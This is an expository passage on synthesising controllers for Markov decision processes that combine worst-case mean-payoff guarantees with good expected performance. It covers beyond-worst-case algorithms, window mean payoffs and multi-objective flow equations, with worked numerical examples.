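An MDP with $n$ states can have up to $2^n$ winning components, too many to list. The planner needs only the maximal ones, which are not contained in any larger winning component. If two winning components overlap, their union is also winning, because the controller can stay in whichever of the two it is in. Maximal components therefore never overlap, so there are at most $n$ of them. The planner loses nothing by ignoring the smaller components, because from anywhere in a large component the controller can reach a smaller one inside it with probability one and stay there. The large component's expected average is therefore at least as good as the smaller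 one's.

### The algorithm

Bruyère and colleagues' seven-step algorithm takes as input a game, a model of how the environment usually behaves, a guarantee $\mu$ and an expectation threshold $\nu$.

1. **Shift the guarantee to zero.** Write $\mu = a/b$ with whole numbers $a$ and $b$, where $b$ is positive, and replace every weight $w$ by $bw - a$. A run's mean payoff is above $\mu$ exactly when its new mean payoff is above 0. The second threshold becomes $b\nu - a$. With $\mu = 9/10$, for example, a weight of 1 stays 1 and a weight of −3 becomes −39.
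2. **Remove the states that lose the game.** A mean-payoff game solver finds all states from which the controller cannot secure a positive average against an unrestricted opponent. The controller must never enter any of them, because earlier earnings would not help. If the starting state is among them, the answer is "no".
3. **Take the product with the environment model.** The model may have a memory of its own. In a machine that serves tasks, for instance, a long task might be more likely after another long one. The planner pairs every state with every memory value of the model, so that the probabilities depend only on the current pair.
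4. **Find the maximal winning end components.**
5. **Set all weights outside these components to zero.**
6. **Maximise the expected mean payoff** of the modified MDP by linear programming. Call the result $\nu^*$.
7. **Compare.** The answer is "yes" if $\nu^*$ is above the shifted expectation threshold, and "no" otherwise.

The fifth step makes settling in a losing component worse than settling in a winning one. A run that settles outside the winning components now earns zero, while the best expected average in each winning component is positive because the controller can secure a positive average there. The controller can also always reach a winning component. From every state left after step 2, it has a strategy that wins the game. If it follows this strategy against chance, every run has a positive average, so runs can settle only in winning components.

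Step 4 needs more care because a losing component can contain a winning one. Bruyère and colleagues give an example in which the controller can enter a lottery. With probability 1/2 it reaches a state with a profitable loop, and otherwise it returns to the start after three steps, having lost 1. The loop is winning on its own, but the whole component is losing because an opponent could send the controller back every time and hold the average at −1/3. The planner finds such cases as follows.

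1. It splits the MDP into its maximal end components, winning or not, which takes polynomial time.
2. In each of them, it solves the mean-payoff game with the opponent restricted to arrows of positive probability.
3. If the controller wins from every state, the planner keeps the component. If not, it deletes the states from which the controller loses and repeats the procedure on the rest.

The planner deletes at least one state before each repetition, so there are at most about as many repetitions as states. In the lottery example, it deletes the three states on the losing cycle and keeps the loop. The controller may still enter the lottery, but only a limited number of times before it has to take another exit. It can therefore reach the loop with probability arbitrarily close to one, but not equal to it.

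### Repairing losses

Inside a winning component, the controller can use two memoryless strategies. The expectation strategy earns the best average, $e$, when transitions are random, but may lose when an opponent chooses them. The safe strategy guarantees an average $m > 0$ against any opponent limited to transitions of positive probability, but usually earns less than $e$. Bruyère and colleagues combine the two strategies using two numbers, $K$ and $L$.

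1. Follow the expectation strategy for $K$ steps and add up the payoffs.
2. If the sum is positive, go back to 1. Otherwise, follow the safe strategy for $L$ steps and then go back to 1.

For the guarantee, $L$ must be large enough to repair the worst possible loss. Let $W$ be the largest absolute weight and $n$ the number of states. The first phase loses at most $KW$. In the repair phase, every complete cycle has an average of at least $m$, and at most $n$ steps lie outside complete cycles, each costing at most $W$. The repair therefore brings in at least $(L - n)m - nW$, which is more than $KW$ whenever

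$$L > \frac{(K + n)W}{m} + n.$$

The total over both phases is then positive, and since all weights are integers, it is at least 1. Each period of two phases lasts at most $K + L$ steps, so every run has a mean payoff of at least $1/(K+L)$.

For the expectation, repairs must be rare. The longer the first phase, the closer its average is likely to be to $e$. Bruyère and colleagues use a version of Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains: for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there are positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that, for all sufficiently large $K$,

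$$\mathbb{P}\left(\left|\text{average over } K \text{ steps} - e\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le c_1 e^{-c_2 K \varepsilon^2}.$$

A repair is needed only if the average over the first phase is 0 or less, which is at least $e$ below its expected value. The probability of a repair therefore falls exponentially in $K$, while the length of a repair grows only linearly. Their product, the expected number of repair steps per period, tends to zero. For large $K$, the controller spends almost all its time on the expectation strategy, and its expected average approaches $e$.

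The inequality requires an expectation strategy that always ends up in the same recurrent part of the component. Such a strategy always exists, because if an optimal strategy could settle in several recurrent parts, all of them would be equally good, and the controller could head for just one.

### A constructed example

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this works. At every step, the controller chooses between a safe action, which yields 1, and a risky one, which yields 5 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2, for an expected payoff of 3.4. The mean payoff must be above 0 on every run.

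A memoryless controller must always take the safe action and gets 1. Randomising does not help, because any fixed chance of taking the risky action allows a run on which the controller always takes it and loses 3 each time.

With memory, the controller can take the risky action $K$ times and then check the sum. The worst possible sum is $-3K$, so $L = 3K + 1$ safe steps always repair the damage. If $p$ is the probability of needing a repair, the expected average is the expected payoff of a period divided by its expected length:

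$$\frac{3.4K + pL}{K + pL} = 3.4 - 2.4 \cdot \frac{pL}{K + pL}.$$

| $K$ | $L$ | Chance of a repair | Expected average | Average on the worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 2.33 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.67% | 3.35 | 1/21 |
| 10 | 31 | 0.086% | 3.394 | 1/41 |
| 20 | 61 | 0.0015% | 3.3999 | 1/81 |

At $K = 20$, the guarantee lowers the reward by about a ten-thousandth of a point per step. Hoeffding's inequality for independent payoffs bounds the chance of a repair by $e^{-0.36K}$, or about 0.07% at $K = 20$, and the true chance is far lower.

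The average doesn't always improve as $K$ grows. It falls from 3.11 with $K = 2$ to 2.78 with $K = 3$. One success in two attempts leaves a sum of 2, while one success in three leaves −1 and triggers a ten-step repair.

The controller must also track the sum. If it simply alternated between $K$ risky steps and $3K + 1$ safe ones, it would meet the guarantee but average only about 1.6, however large $K$ was.

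A stricter guarantee makes repairs longer and more frequent but hardly changes the expected average. Suppose the mean payoff must be above 0.9 and the safe action pays 1. The controller must then make a repair whenever the sum after $K$ steps is $0.9K$ or less, and each repair takes $39K + 1$ steps. With $K = 20$, a repair takes 781 safe steps, and the expected average is still 3.35. With $K = 40$, the expected average is 3.3995. The best average therefore stays at 3.4, or as close to it as one likes, for every guarantee below 1. If the mean payoff must be above 1, the problem has no solution, because no strategy can guarantee that.

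So inside a winning component, the guarantee barely lowers the best average. Having to settle in a different component can lower it substantially, as in the game above, where a guarantee of 0 reduces it from 4 to 3.

This is partly because a mean-payoff guarantee is lenient. With $K = 20$, the controller can lose 60 points in a row before it reacts. A planner who needs decent results over, say, every hundred steps would require a different guarantee.

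### Moves that the model rules out

So far, the opponent has used only moves that chance could also make, but a sure guarantee must also cover arrows with probability zero. In the round of component B that normally pays 1, the environment can instead take a probability-zero arrow that pays −1. An opponent who used it could keep the average in B negative.

Bruyère and colleagues deal with this by adding a rule, and call the result a witness-and-secure strategy. The controller alternates between risk and repair as before, but as soon as the environment makes a move with probability zero, the controller switches permanently to a strategy that wins the unrestricted game. Every remaining state has such a strategy, because step 2 of the algorithm removed the states without one. From B, the controller would go to C and collect 1 per step from then on. Losses before the switch don't affect the mean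 payoff.

When chance picks the moves, the switch has probability zero, so it does not change the expected average. The test for winning components can therefore ignore arrows with probability zero. If it counted them, B would be a losing component and the best average in the game would be 2 instead of 3.

A permanent switch is a drastic reaction to what may be a harmless event the modeller forgot. In B, one such event would lower the controller's average from almost 3 down to 1 for the rest of the run. Bruyère and colleagues mention gentler rules, such as switching only if the move is really dangerous or after a certain number of deviations. They chose the simple rule because it is enough for the proof and easier to analyse. Moves that are only more or less frequent than the model predicts need no such rule, because the guarantee does not depend on the probabilities, though the expected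 average does.

### Getting to the right component

The controller usually starts outside the component where it is meant to settle, and it may have no way to reach that component on every run. In the example game, random states on the way to B can delay the controller for any length of time. If it kept heading for B indefinitely, some run might never arrive and might not meet the guarantee.

The complete strategy therefore follows the optimal strategy of the modified MDP from step 6 for only $N$ steps. If the controller is then in a winning component, it plays the witness-and-secure strategy there for ever. Otherwise, it switches to a strategy that wins the game. The probability that the controller has not reached a winning component by then falls exponentially in $N$, so the expected average of the whole strategy approaches $\nu^*$ as $N$ and $K$ grow.

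In B, the controller can use risky phases of $K = 10$ steps, or five rounds. It needs a repair only if all five rounds pay −1, which has probability 1/32. A repair of $L = 12$ steps brings in 6 and turns the sum from −5 to 1. The expected average is 2.91. (Bruyère and colleagues use $K = L = 2$ in this component and give an average of 13/6. But two steps of repair only bring the sum from −1 back to 0, which is not enough for a mean payoff above 0. With $L = 4$ the guarantee holds and the average is 1.75.)

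After $N = 6$ steps, the controller is in B with probability 3/8. Otherwise it goes to C and earns 1 per step, so with $K = 10$ and $L = 12$ the overall average is about 1.7. After 25 steps, it is very likely to be in B, and the overall average is above 2, more than any strategy could earn in C. No finite-memory strategy that meets the guarantee reaches an average of 3, but for any threshold below 3, some choice of $N$, $K$ and $L$ gives a higher average.

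### Computing time and memory

Like mean-payoff games, the BWC problem is in both NP and coNP. A certificate for the answer can list the results of the algorithm's polynomially many calls to the game solver, each with its own certificate. In a 2013 seminar talk, Bruyère and colleagues described this as extra modelling power "for free".

Because the BWC guarantee is a strict inequality, turning a mean-payoff game into a BWC problem requires adjusting the worst-case threshold. In a game with $n$ states and integer weights, memoryless play ends in a cycle of at most $n$ steps, so its average cannot lie strictly between $-1/n$ and 0. The controller can therefore secure at least 0 exactly when it can guarantee more than $-1/n$. To test this, we set the worst-case threshold to $-1/n$ and the expectation threshold so low that every strategy meets it.

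The planner also needs a safe strategy for the repairs, and knowing the values of the game alone does not readily give one. Dorfman and Zwick show that knowing an optimal strategy for the opponent would not make the search much easier either. The best reply to that strategy is easy to compute, but it may do badly if the opponent plays differently.

The controller's memory can be much larger than the description of the problem, because the controller has to count steps up to $K$ and $L$ and store a sum between $-KW$ and $KW$. Bruyère and colleagues show that $K$ and $L$ need only be polynomial in the values of the weights and thresholds, which makes the memory pseudo-polynomial. They note in the conference version that such a controller is still easy to write down, since it consists of a few memoryless strategies and some integer counters.

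They also prove that this much memory can be necessary. In their example, a safe round of two steps gives a reward of 2, and a risky round of two steps gives $-X$ or $X + 5$ with equal probability. The safe rounds average 1 per step and the risky ones 5/4. To get an expected average above 1 with a guarantee of 0, the controller has to keep playing risky rounds, and a single loss of $X$ takes more than $X/2$ safe rounds to repair. With $X = 1{,}000{,}000$, it has to count to about 500,000. A controller with a small counter cannot get above 1 with this guarantee, although one came very close to the optimum in the deadline games with the same kind of lower bound.

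The phases may have to be long. In the same example with $X = 1{,}000$, a controller that repairs every loss immediately averages about 1.001. To get close to 5/4, it must let gains and losses cancel out over many risky rounds. Each round gains 2.5 on average with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so the expected total gain equals one standard deviation of the total only after about 160,000 rounds.

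## What unbounded memory adds, and what bounded windows change

The strategies in the previous section all use finite memory, so they must eventually leave a losing component to keep a sure guarantee, even if that component is the most rewarding part of the MDP. A strategy with unbounded memory can track its exact running total, which sometimes lets it stay without breaking the guarantee.

### Profiting from a losing component

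Bruyère and colleagues give an example with two components. In the first, the controller plays two-step rounds, each paying a total of 4 with probability 9/10 and −4 with probability 1/10, for an expected average of 1.6 per step. After any round, the controller can move permanently to the second component, where it gets −1 at every step. The mean payoff must be above −3/2 on every run.

The first component is losing, because an opponent could make the reward −4 in every round, or −2 per step. A finite-memory controller that meets the guarantee therefore ends up in the second component with probability one, and its expected average reward is −1.

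With unbounded memory, the controller can keep a running total and leave only when the total is zero or less at the end of a round. The mean payoff is −1 if it leaves and at least 0 if it never does, since the total then stays positive after every round. Both values are above −3/2, so every run is safe.

The controller loses the first round with probability 1/10 and leaves at once. Otherwise it is one win ahead, and by the standard formula for a gambler's ruin its total returns to zero with probability 1/9. The overall chance of leaving is $\frac{1}{10} + \frac{9}{10} \cdot \frac{1}{9} = \frac{1}{5}$. On the other runs the average settles at 1.6, so the expected average is $0.8 \times 1.6 - 0.2 = 1.08$. (Bruyère and colleagues put the chance of leaving at 1/9, which overlooks the forced first round. They need only a lower bound above −1, so their conclusion stands.)

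The controller does better still if it tolerates some debt, since a fixed debt does not affect the mean payoff.

| Leave when the total falls to | Chance of ever leaving | Expected average |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1/9 | 1.311 |
| −8 | 1/81 | 1.568 |
| −12 | 1/729 | 1.596 |

A bounded counter cannot do this. Suppose it stops at 40, which means ten wins ahead. Once it reads 40, further wins don't change it, and ten losses in a row bring it down to zero even if the controller is thousands of wins ahead. The probability of ten losses in a row is only one in ten billion, but on an endless run they eventually happen with probability one. The controller then has to leave, because the counter reads the same as it would on a run with nothing left.

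### A floor that rises

A fixed floor under the total is enough in this example because the guarantee of −3/2 leaves plenty of slack. In general, the floor has to rise in proportion to the time elapsed. For example, if the mean payoff must be above 0, a run whose total stays at 1 forever fails because its average tends to 0.

Clemente and Raskin build a strategy of this kind for any end component, winning or losing. They first remove every state from which the controller cannot win the mean-payoff game. Every remaining state has a safe strategy with an average above 0, though that strategy may leave the component. The expectation strategy stays inside the component and averages $e > 0$. With a single reward, the construction works as follows for any $\nu$ between 0 and $e$.

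1. Follow the expectation strategy in phases of $K$ steps, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and keep the total since the start of the run.
2. If the total at the end of phase $i$ is not above $\nu(i+1)K$, switch permanently to the safe strategy.
3. If the total at any moment during phase $i \ge 1$ is not above $\nu i K/2$, switch as well.

So the controller enters phase $i$ with more than $\nu i K$ and may lose up to half of that before it gives up.

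Every run is safe, whatever $K$ is. If the controller switches, the safe strategy secures an average above 0, and the earlier steps do not matter. If it never switches, its total during phase $i$ is above $\nu i K/2$, after at most $(i+1)K$ steps. Its running average is therefore above

$$\frac{\nu}{2} \cdot \frac{i}{i+1},$$

which tends to $\nu/2$, so the mean payoff is at least $\nu/2$.

The expected average is close to $e$ if the controller rarely switches. A switch at the end of phase $i$ requires the average over $(i+1)K$ steps to be at most $\nu$, although its expected value is $e$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this falls exponentially in $(i+1)K$. A switch during phase $i$ requires the total to drop by at least $\nu i K/2$ from its value at the start of the phase. When a total tends to rise, the chance that it ever drops by $N$ is at most $c^N/(1-c)$ for some constant $c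 < 1$ and all sufficiently large $N$.

Both chances are therefore at most $a\,b^{iK}$, or $a\,b^{(i+1)K}$ for the end of a phase, with constants $a$ and $b < 1$ that depend on neither $i$ nor $K$. Over all phases, each kind of switch has a total chance of at most

$$a\left(b^{K} + b^{2K} + b^{3K} + \dots\right) = \frac{a\,b^{K}}{1 - b^{K}},$$

which vanishes as $K$ grows. If $s$ is the chance of ever switching, the expected average is at least $(1-s)e$.

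The sum converges because the controller's reserve grows from phase to phase, making each phase much less likely to cause a switch than the one before. With a bounded counter, the reserve stops growing, so the chance of a switch in each phase stays above a fixed positive number and the controller eventually switches with probability one.

The result also simplifies planning, because the planner can remove the losing states and maximise the expected mean payoff over the rest, without looking for winning components. In the game with components A, B and C from the previous section, a guarantee of 0 no longer lowers the best average from 4 to 3, because the controller can stay in A. Clemente and Raskin conclude that the one-reward problem with unbounded memory is in both NP and coNP, which settles a question that Bruyère and colleagues left open.

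Inside a winning component, unbounded memory has a smaller use. The strategy that alternates between risk and repair approaches the best average $e$, but with a fixed phase length it usually falls slightly short. Bruyère and colleagues lengthen the phases after every repair, so that repairs take up a vanishing share of the time and the expected average is exactly $e$. (The phases must lengthen slowly, and each period must end with an average above some fixed positive level. If a positive total were enough, the average could sink to 0 on a run with endless repairs.)

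### What a real controller can do

Storage is hardly an obstacle to infinite-memory strategies, because the number of digits in a total grows only logarithmically. Bruyère and colleagues exclude these strategies as impractical, but in their example a 64-bit counter would take about 73,000 years to fill up, even if the controller played a million rounds a second and won them all.

Even the small counter that stops at ten wins ahead takes about 4.9 billion rounds on average to empty once full, or 155 years at one round per second. During that time the controller earns about 1.6 per step, but its mean payoff is −1 because it will eventually leave. The gap between finite and infinite memory in this example is therefore a poor guide to what a controller would earn during its working life.

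A more serious objection is that a controller with a large surplus reacts slowly. If the odds changed after a million net wins so that every round was a loss, the controller with the exact total would lose a million rounds before leaving, while the one with the small counter would leave after ten. The rising floor has the same drawback, because the loss the controller tolerates in a phase grows in proportion to its running time. An engineer who doubts that the probabilities will stay the same may well prefer the smaller memory.

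### Averages over bounded windows

The strategies can wait this long because bad stretches of any length need not lower the mean payoff. For example, the sequence −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, …, in which the stretches grow by one each time, has a mean payoff of 0 even though its losing stretches get longer and longer. The mean payoff is therefore a poor measure for something like a power plant, where a surplus next year does not make up for a month without power.

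A window mean payoff requires the average to recover within a limited time. Fix a level $\lambda$ and a length $\ell$. A window opens at every step of a run, and it closes as soon as the average since it opened is at least $\lambda$. The window that opens at step $i$ closes in time if

$$\frac{1}{j}\sum_{k=0}^{j-1} w_{i+k} \ge \lambda \quad \text{for some } j \in \{1, \dots, \ell\}.$$

*Expected Window Mean-Payoff* (2018) distinguishes several versions of the requirement.

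- In the *direct fixed* version, every window closes within $\ell$ steps.
- In the *fixed* version, this holds from some point on, so a run may break the rule finitely often.
- In the *bounded* version, the planner does not choose $\ell$. A run meets the requirement if some length works for it, again from some point on.

The window mean payoff of a run is the highest level it can sustain in this sense. For the sequence above, it is −1 in both the fixed and the bounded version, because however long the window is, the run keeps producing longer stretches of losses.

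Suppose a power plant can produce up to 200 megawatts and must average 100 over windows of at most 24 hours. It can make up for a 12-hour outage by running at full power for the next 12 hours. After a 13-hour outage, the window that opened when the outage began cannot close in time. The fixed version, however, allows even a ten-year outage if it happens only once.

The controller only has to track the oldest open window. If a window's average has been below $\lambda$ up to some moment and the window closes later, the steps after that moment must have averaged more than $\lambda$, so any window that opened at that moment has closed too.

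Against an opponent, an algorithm can solve the fixed version in time polynomial in the size of the model and the value of $\ell$. *Life is Random, Time is Not* (2019) reports that the bounded version is in NP and coNP and is as hard as a mean-payoff game. If the controller can win the bounded version, a single window length works for every run.

### Why one switch is enough

Gaba and Guha maximise the expected window mean payoff among strategies that also guarantee a window mean payoff of at least $\alpha$. The guarantee may hold surely, almost surely, or with probability at least $p$. For fixed windows, all three problems are in P if the window length $\ell$ is given in unary. For bounded windows, all three are in both NP and coNP. In each case, the complexity is the same as for maximising the expectation without the guarantee.

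This happens because a surplus no longer carries over. Suppose that, in some end component, an opponent could always keep a window at level $\lambda$ open for more than $\ell$ steps. Random transitions can match the opponent's moves, and over a stretch of bounded length the probability of this has a positive minimum. With probability one, such windows therefore keep recurring, whatever the controller has earned before. So when a run settles in a component, its window mean payoff is, with probability one, no higher than a level the controller could have guaranteed there against an opponent.

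A controller with a sure guarantee can therefore proceed as follows.

1. Avoid every state from which an opponent could prevent a window mean payoff of $\alpha$.
2. In what remains, follow a strategy with the highest expected window mean payoff for $N$ steps.
3. If the run has by then reached a region where that strategy can hold its level against any opponent, stay there. Otherwise, switch permanently to a strategy that guarantees $\alpha$.

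With an ordinary mean payoff, the controller has to alternate forever between taking risks and recovering losses, because the place where it settles is not safe under the expectation strategy. With bounded windows, that place is safe, and the controller switches strategy only once, on runs that do not reach it in time. The probability of needing the switch falls exponentially in $N$, so the expectation can be made arbitrarily close to the best value after step 1, which no strategy can exceed, even with infinite memory. Infinite memory helped in the earlier example because old winnings could serve as a reserve, but they do not count towards later windows.

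With an almost-sure guarantee, the planner removes only the states from which the controller cannot reach $\alpha$ with probability one. If the guarantee has to hold only with probability $p$, the controller may need to randomise, for example to take exactly the risk it is allowed.

The drawback of the window measure is that it makes the expectation almost as conservative as the guarantee. In the previous section's constructed example, a safe action yields 1, and a risky one yields 5 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2. The best expected mean payoff is 3.4. For every window length, however, the best expected window mean payoff is 1, no better than always choosing the safe action, because a controller that keeps taking risks will repeatedly encounter windows in which every risky action yields −3.

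A planner can avoid this by using windows for the guarantee and the ordinary mean payoff for the expectation. Suppose that, in the same example, every window at level 0 must close within 4 steps. The controller can gamble until it loses, take the safe action three times to recover, and start again, which gives an average of 2.5. With windows of 8 steps, it can risk a second gamble after a loss and take six safe steps if it loses that one too, which raises the average to 3.0. So even a guarantee over very short windows lowers the average only modestly from 3.4, provided that the planner still uses the ordinary mean payoff for the expectation.

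### A higher level with probability one, or nearly so

*Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) replaces the expectation with a second guarantee. Every run must have a window mean payoff of at least $\alpha$, and the controller should also reach a higher level $\beta$ with very high probability. The *sure-almost-sure* problem requires a single strategy that reaches $\beta$ with probability one. The *sure-limit-sure* problem requires, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, a strategy, which may depend on $\varepsilon$, that reaches $\beta$ with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

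If $\beta$ is the only requirement, the two are equivalent in an MDP. Adding the sure guarantee makes them differ, as one of Gaba's examples shows. In this example, windows may be at most 2 steps long, and the levels are $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$. The controller can wait in a state where it earns enough to sustain level 1, or try to reach a state where it can sustain level 5. A failed attempt brings it back after two steps whose average is below 1.

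To reach the better state with probability one, the controller must keep trying until it succeeds. But on the run where every attempt fails, it leaves infinitely many windows open, which breaks the sure guarantee. It can instead try $N$ times and then wait forever. Increasing $N$ brings its chance of success arbitrarily close to one but never to one, as in the coin game of Yamauchi and Tei.

With an ordinary mean payoff, the controller could do better by waiting longer and longer between attempts, so that failed attempts took up a vanishing share of the time. It would then succeed with probability one, and even on the run where it never succeeded, its mean payoff would be at least 1. With windows, spacing the attempts out doesn't help, because each failure counts in full. Gaba points out that this is why the usual method of switching infinitely often between a safe and an ambitious strategy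 does not carry over from mean payoffs.

Gaba's algorithm for the sure-almost-sure problem works outwards from the states where success is certain.

1. Remove all states from which the controller cannot guarantee $\alpha$.
2. Collect the states from which it can guarantee $\beta$. Call this set $W$.
3. Find the random states outside $W$ from which chance may lead into $W$ at the next step. Each visit to one of them is an attempt.
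4. Add to $W$ every state from which the controller can make infinitely many attempts with probability one, while every window at level $\alpha$ closes within $\ell$ steps on every run.
5. Add every state from which the controller can force its way into $W$, and return to step 3 until step 4 adds nothing.

Step 4 uses the direct version of the requirement, which allows no exceptions. If the controller had to leave a window open before each new attempt, some run would contain infinitely many open windows. When the windows always close, the controller can keep trying without harm. It reaches $W$ with probability one, and a run that never reaches $W$ still sustains $\alpha$.

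For the sure-limit-sure problem, the planner first removes the states that cannot guarantee $\alpha$, then finds the states from which the controller can reach $\beta$ with probability one using only the states that remain. The order of these steps matters, as another of Gaba's examples shows. The controller can stay put and sustain $\alpha$, or enter a random state that leads to $\beta$ with probability one but could, on a single run, keep the controller below $\alpha$ for ever. No strategy from that starting point meets both requirements.

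Both problems are in P for fixed windows, again with $\ell$ counted by its value, and in both NP and coNP for bounded ones, so neither is harder than its two requirements taken separately. With $n$ states and fixed windows, a sure-almost-sure strategy needs at most on the order of $n\ell$ memory values, but a sure-limit-sure strategy may need exponentially many in $n$ because it has to count its attempts. For instance, if an attempt succeeds only when ten fair coin tosses in a row come up heads, the controller needs about 4,700 attempts to succeed with probability 99%.

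## Several rewards at once: the flow equations

A planner often has several conflicting goals. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a computer system designer who wants high performance and low power consumption. In such a model, every arrow has a vector of weights, one for each goal, and every run has one mean payoff per goal. The thresholds $\mu$ and $\nu$ are also vectors, and a strategy has to beat them in every entry.

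With a single reward, the only conflict is between the guarantee and the average, but the averages of several rewards can also conflict with each other, so there may be no strategy that is best for all of them, even without a guarantee.

### Time against energy

The machine from the first section, which serves short and long tasks, has a second configuration that is faster but uses more energy. The controller sees each task before deciding whether to switch. Clemente and Raskin, who credit the task system to Zwick and Paterson (1996), use the following costs.

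| | Short task | Long task | Extra cost of switching to this configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration 0 | 30 time, 2 energy | 60 time, 4 energy | 4 time, 2 energy |
| Configuration 1 | 2 time, 10 energy | 8 time, 20 energy | 8 time, 6 energy |

Suppose the mean time per task must not exceed 24, whatever tasks arrive, and the expected energy per task should be as low as possible. A controller that always uses configuration 0 has an expected energy of only 3 units per task, but its mean time is 60 if all tasks are long. A controller that always uses configuration 1 has a mean time of at most 8, but its expected energy is 15.

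Clemente and Raskin suggest a fixed schedule that serves $\alpha$ tasks in configuration 0, then $\beta$ tasks in configuration 1, and repeats. Their formulas simplify to

$$\text{worst-case time} = \frac{60\alpha + 8\beta + 12}{\alpha + \beta}, \qquad \text{expected energy} = \frac{3\alpha + 15\beta + 8}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

The 12 and the 8 are the time and energy for switching back and forth once per cycle. Clemente and Raskin use $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, which gives a time of 24 and an energy of 14. The other rows of the table are calculated from the same formulas.

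| Tasks in configuration 0 | Tasks in configuration 1 | Worst-case time | Expected energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 24 | 14 |
| 5 | 12 | 24 | 11.94 |
| 13 | 30 | 24 | 11.56 |
| 40 | 91 | 23.97 | 11.40 |

Longer blocks are better because the machine switches less often. As the blocks grow, the energy approaches 11.31, and the machine serves 4 of every 13 tasks in configuration 0.

No fixed schedule of this kind can do better than that, but a controller that reacts to the tasks might. When many short tasks arrive, the machine is faster than the worst case and could stay in configuration 0 for longer. To find out how much this would save, the planner needs a method that covers all strategies.

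### The equations

Brázdil and colleagues describe a strategy by how often it uses each action. The flow equations are shortest in the textbook form of an MDP, where the controller picks an action in every state. Let $A(s)$ be the set of actions available in state $s$, $p_a(s)$ the probability that action $a$ leads to $s$, and $w_i(a)$ the $i$-th reward for $a$.

The controller has two modes. It starts in a travelling mode, in which it heads for the end components where it will settle. At some point, it switches permanently to a settled mode, in which it stays in one component and takes each action there with a fixed long-run frequency. The unknowns, none of which may be negative, are

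- $y_a$, the expected number of times that the controller takes action $a$ while travelling,
- $y_s$, the probability that it switches to the settled mode in state $s$, and
- $x_a$, the long-run frequency of action $a$, averaged over all runs.

Four groups of constraints connect them.

**Travelling.** For every state $s$, with $s_0$ as the starting state,

$$\mathbf{1}[s = s_0] + \sum_{a} y_a\, p_a(s) = \sum_{a \in A(s)} y_a + y_s.$$

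The left side is the expected number of arrivals in $s$, counting the start as an arrival in $s_0$. After each arrival, the controller either takes another travelling action or switches modes.

**Switching.** The values $y_s$ of all states in maximal end components add up to 1, and for every maximal end component $C$,

$$\sum_{s \in C} y_s = \sum_{a \in C} x_a.$$

The probability of settling in $C$ must equal the share of long-run time spent there.

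**Long-run balance.** For every state $s$,

$$\sum_{a} x_a\, p_a(s) = \sum_{a \in A(s)} x_a.$$

In the long run, the controller enters each state as often as it leaves it.

**Rewards.** For every reward $i$, with $v_i$ as the required expected mean payoff,

$$\sum_{a} x_a\, w_i(a) \ge v_i.$$

The travelling actions do not appear here, because no finite stretch of a run affects a mean payoff.

All these constraints are linear, so linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether some strategy achieves the vector $v$. It can also maximise one expected reward while keeping the others above given levels.

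### A solution by hand

One of Brázdil and colleagues' examples is small enough to solve by hand. It has two maximal end components, here called A and B. In A, every step gives the reward vector (0, 2). In B, an action in the main state gives (0, 1) and leads to a side state with probability 0.3; otherwise, the process stays in the main state. The only action in the side state gives (1, 0) and leads back to the main state. At the start, the controller can either go straight to A or choose an action that leads to A or B with probability 1/2 each.

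Let $q$ be the probability of settling in B. The travelling equations limit $q$ to at most 1/2, because even a controller that always gambles reaches B only half the time. By the balance equation for the side state, the frequency of the action there is 0.3 times that of the action in the main state. Together the two frequencies add up to $q$, so they are $3q/13$ and $10q/13$. The expected mean payoffs are therefore

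$$\frac{3q}{13} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10q}{13} + 2(1 - q) = 2 - \frac{16q}{13}.$$

If the planner wants at least 0.1 of the first reward and 1.4 of the second, $q$ must lie between about 0.434 and 0.487. For example, if the controller gambles with probability 0.9, $q$ is 0.45 and the expected payoffs are about 0.104 and 1.446. If the planner wants at least 0.1 and 1.5, there is no solution, because the first requirement implies $q \ge 0.433$ and the second implies $q \le 0.406$.

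### From a solution to a strategy

The planner gets the strategy from the solution by division. On each arrival in $s$ while travelling, the controller switches modes with probability

$$\frac{y_s}{y_s + \sum_{b \in A(s)} y_b}$$

and otherwise picks an action $a$ with probability proportional to $y_a$. Once settled, it picks actions with probabilities proportional to $x_a$. (Brázdil and colleagues give the switching probability as $y_s$ itself, which is correct only if the expected number of arrivals in $s$ is one.) If the frequencies in a component belong to several separate regions, the controller must also settle in each region with the right probability. It can do so because it can reach any state of the component with probability one.

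Such a strategy needs only one bit of memory, for the mode. Brázdil and colleagues show that it needs both that bit and randomisation, using an example in which the controller can stay where it is and earn (1, 0) at every step, or leave for good and earn (0, 1) from then on. If it tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to leave, its expected mean payoffs are (1/2, 1/2). A controller that never randomises either leaves at some point or stays forever, so it gets (0, 1) or (1, 0). A memoryless controller that randomises has the same chance of leaving at every step. If that chance is positive, it eventually leaves with probability one and gets (0, 1). Neither kind of controller can secure (0.4, 0.4). The example refutes an earlier paper's claim that memoryless randomised strategies come arbitrarily close to every achievable vector.

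Brázdil and colleagues also prove that no strategy can do better than the equations allow, even with unlimited memory. The main obstacle is that an arbitrary strategy's action frequencies may keep fluctuating, like the running average in the first section that swings between one third and two thirds. The proof therefore uses the frequencies only at a selected sequence of times, along which they all converge. Because the mean payoff is a lower limit, the limiting frequencies give each reward at least its expected mean payoff, so they can serve as the $x_a$ in a solution.

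### An average that holds on every run

The coin toss achieves (1/2, 1/2) only as an average over runs. On each run, one of the rewards has a mean payoff of 0, so the coin toss does not work if both mean payoffs must be above 0 on every run.

Clemente and Raskin consider a variant in which the controller can move back and forth, each move taking one step that pays nothing. The controller can then stay in one state for $A$ steps, move to the other, stay there for $A$ steps and return. On every run, both mean payoffs are

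$$\frac{A}{2A + 2},$$

which is 0.45 for $A = 9$ and 0.495 for $A = 99$.

This works in every end component. Where an optimal strategy would settle in one of several regions at random, the controller can visit them all in turn and spend the right share of its time in each. If the stays are long, travel between regions has little effect on the mean payoffs, which are then close to the best expected values with probability one. The method of alternating between risk and repair needs such a strategy.

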